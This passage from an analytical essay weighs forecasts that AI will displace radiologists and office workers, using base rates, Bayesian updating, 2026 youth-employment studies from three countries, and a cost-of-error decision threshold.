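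Hinton's forecast fits several classes with different track records. It was a long-range technology forecast by an expert, and in two of the scored collections such forecasts came true 14 percent and 37 percent of the time. It was also a forecast about computers, and about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in that field came true. It can also be compared with earlier tools that were supposed to make radiologists more productive, such as computer-aided detection and digital images, neither of which eliminated the profession. An enthusiast can choose the second class and a skeptic the third, and both can claim to respect the record. Narrow classes contain more similar cases but too few to give a reliable rate, while broad ones include forecasts as different as satellite broadcasting and human hibernation.

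New evidence should then move the estimate up or down from the base rate. Suppose the evidence is five times more likely to appear if the predicted change is near than if it is not, appearing for half of the forecasts that come true and a tenth of those that fail. If the base rate is 14 percent, then of 100 forecasts, 14 come true and 7 of those have the evidence. The other 86 fail, and 8.6 of those have it. So 7 of the 15.6 forecasts with the evidence come true, or 45 percent. With a base rate of 37 percent, 18.5 of 24.8 come true, or 75 percent.

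The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the change is near | Chance of the change, base rate 14% | Chance of the change, base rate 37% |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 14% | 37% |
| 2 times | 25% | 54% |
| 5 times | 45% | 75% |
| 20 times | 77% | 92% |

With the lower base rate, the change becomes an even bet when the evidence is about six times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't. With the higher one, 1.7 times is enough. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether the change is probable, though the choice of reference class matters much less when the evidence is strong enough.

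It is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. An impressive recent result is usually not enough, because most of the forecasters who failed also had one. Simon, for example, had a program that proved theorems in logic. The base rate already includes experts who were excited for good reasons, so counting that excitement again would overstate the case. The evidence has to be something that most failed forecasts lacked.

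Evidence can also be strong for one part of a forecast and weak for another. The success of deep learning with photographs was good evidence in 2016 that software would get better at reading scans. It was much weaker evidence of how many radiologists hospitals would need, because hospitals could easily have kept hiring whether or not the software improved. Hospitals reporting scans without a doctor, insurers paying for those reports, or falling pay for new radiologists would have been far better evidence for the employment forecast, but none of these existed in 2016.

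### Radiologists as a canary

Mousa writes that if the most extreme predictions about AI and jobs were true, radiology should be the canary in the coal mine, the first occupation to show the effects, because its inputs are digital and its main task is recognizing patterns. Gans adds that a canary's survival is better evidence of safe air than its death is of poisonous gas, since the bird may have died of something else. He therefore finds radiologists' survival reassuring for other workers, though he accepts that the signal is imperfect.

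Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that AI is about to displace office workers on a large scale. If it is, assume a 90 percent chance that radiologists would already be in decline. If it is not, assume a 30 percent chance, because lower fees or fewer scans could also cause a decline. Seeing radiologists in decline would then raise the probability of mass displacement from 50 to 75 percent, while seeing them thrive lowers it to 12.5 percent, which is a larger change.

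The result depends on the 90 percent, which assumes that radiologists are exposed to whatever threatens everyone else. Ben West disputes this in *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*. He looked at ten radiology AI products that he had asked a chatbot to pick at random, and found that patients could not legally use any of them in place of a doctor. Only one had a billing code, which a hospital could use only when a person worked alongside the software. Because of such protections, radiologists might have had only a 30 percent chance of declining even with mass displacement on the way, against 20 percent without it. In that case, their survival lowers the probability of mass displacement only from 50 to 47 percent.

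West also argues that a fall in demand should show up in pay. Radiologists' pay has risen faster than prices, so by West's own measure demand for them has not fallen. West and Gans disagree only about what that implies for other workers. West does accept a narrower lesson, that offhand remarks by machine-learning researchers are not reliable economic forecasts. The record supports that lesson better than the general claim that AI forecasts fail.

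The other weakness in the canary argument is that the software has changed. Until 2025 radiologists mostly worked alongside programs that each looked for a single finding, and Gans himself wrote that AI was "far, far away" from a system that could diagnose an image without being told what to look for. RADAR and the latest chatbots have since come much closer. The profession's survival up to 2025 is therefore good evidence about narrow tools but weak evidence about general ones, which hospitals have barely started to use. Radiologists' vacancies and pay over the next few years will be a better test of the general tools.

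The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI does not make a "quantum leap" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. He compares radiologists to accountants, whom people expected spreadsheets to replace in the 1990s but who moved into advisory work instead. His condition is sound, but it leaves the main dispute open, because people who forecast mass job losses within a few years mostly expect AI to be able to do nearly all the tasks in an office job, which is the case he sets aside.

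### Forecasts about office jobs, and the evidence of 2026

The best-known current forecast comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030. Mullins's collection would have excluded the forecast because it says "could", but most people heard it as a prediction, as they did Hinton's "it might be ten years".

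Amodei has since qualified his forecast. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, May 2026) reported that he was changing his account, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he now argues AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. But when Bloomberg asked whether the forecast still stood, he said he was "still the same order of concern" and would not update the 50 percent figure, according to Telecom Live's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions*. The newer version is more reasonable, but it is harder to prove wrong because it allows for both job losses and growth.

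Amodei's warning is much bolder than the median forecasts for the US economy in 2030, even those of AI company employees. Two forecasts about radiologists have also not yet reached their deadlines. Emanuel's ends in 2027 and can come true only if the profession collapses within about a year, while Khosla's runs to 2029.

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune 2026). Studies of young workers are less reassuring. The most detailed, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell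 by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent in July 2025.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, according to a study by the French central bank and the business school HEC Paris, occupations exposed to AI now hire about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts each year. A Statistics Canada study, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

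| Country and measure | Period | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, employment at ages 22–25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, permanent hires at ages 21–29 (Le Monde Informatique) | November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, hiring rate at ages 15–29 (CityNews) | Six months before November 2022 to six months before August 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

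In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, questions blaming AI for an economy-wide decline and lists US tariffs and swings in immigration among the other causes. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work, but it measured the change from 2019, so part of it may predate ChatGPT.

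In France, permanent contracts also ended less often, by 23 percent in the most exposed jobs and 6 percent in the least exposed. Some of the fall in hiring may have happened because fewer workers left, so employers had fewer posts to fill. Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

The American result is the most alarming of the three, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, call its diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address some of these doubts in the revised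 paper. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer jobs and account for interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. It is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. A Swedish study that compared young workers within the same employer found a smaller gap of 6.5 percent up to June 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*.

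AI is probably causing some of the fall in hiring of young Americans, but nobody knows how much. By Gans's logic this is the weaker kind of signal, since young workers can do badly for many reasons, and it is well short of what Amodei described. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap for young workers widened by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, which is less than half even if AI caused all of it. Straight-line projections of AI's test scores have recently been too low, so Amodei's forecast is still possible, but only if the trend speeds up.

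### The costs of the two errors

Whether to act on a forecast depends on the cost of being wrong as well as on its probability. Let p be the probability that the forecast is true, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the forecast has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when p is greater than

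F ÷ (F + M)

The costs below are invented, but their proportions are meant to be plausible for a forecast that radiologists will soon be obsolete.

| Decision | F, cost of a false alarm | M, cost of ignoring a true one | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals stop training radiologists | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| A student chooses another specialty | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A medical college tracks vacancies and pay every month | 1 | 19 | 5% |

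Hospitals should keep training radiologists even at 75 percent, the highest of the three probabilities in the earlier example, and the college should collect the figures even at 14 percent, the lowest. The choice of reference class therefore doesn't change either decision. It does matter to the student, who should stay in radiology at 14 percent and leave at 45.

The ratio for hospitals is 8 to 2 because a surplus of radiologists is much easier to correct than a shortage. If hospitals ignored a true forecast and stopped training only when demand collapsed, roughly six years' worth of trainees, or about 7,000 people, would finish with poor job prospects, though they could retrain in another specialty. If hospitals had stopped training in 2017 because of a false forecast, the country would now be short of about 4,800 radiologists, and patients would be waiting longer for a diagnosis.

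A false alarm does a student much less harm, since another specialty also offers a good career. Talk of replacement is unlikely to worsen the shortage of radiologists while applicants outnumber training places, though Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that it will do so by discouraging medical students.

A false alarm is easier to correct for office workers than for radiologists, because a company can restart junior hiring within months, while training a radiologist takes most of a decade. Still, the people kept out by a false alarm may have lost a year or two at the start of their careers. When AT&T automated its switchboards, the people already in the job suffered most. In the American payroll data, the losses come mainly from reduced hiring, so ignoring a true alarm would mainly hurt people who have not started yet and have no employer to warn them or pay them severance. Monthly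 figures would help them most, and the Stanford laboratory that published the payroll study has begun to update its main results every month.
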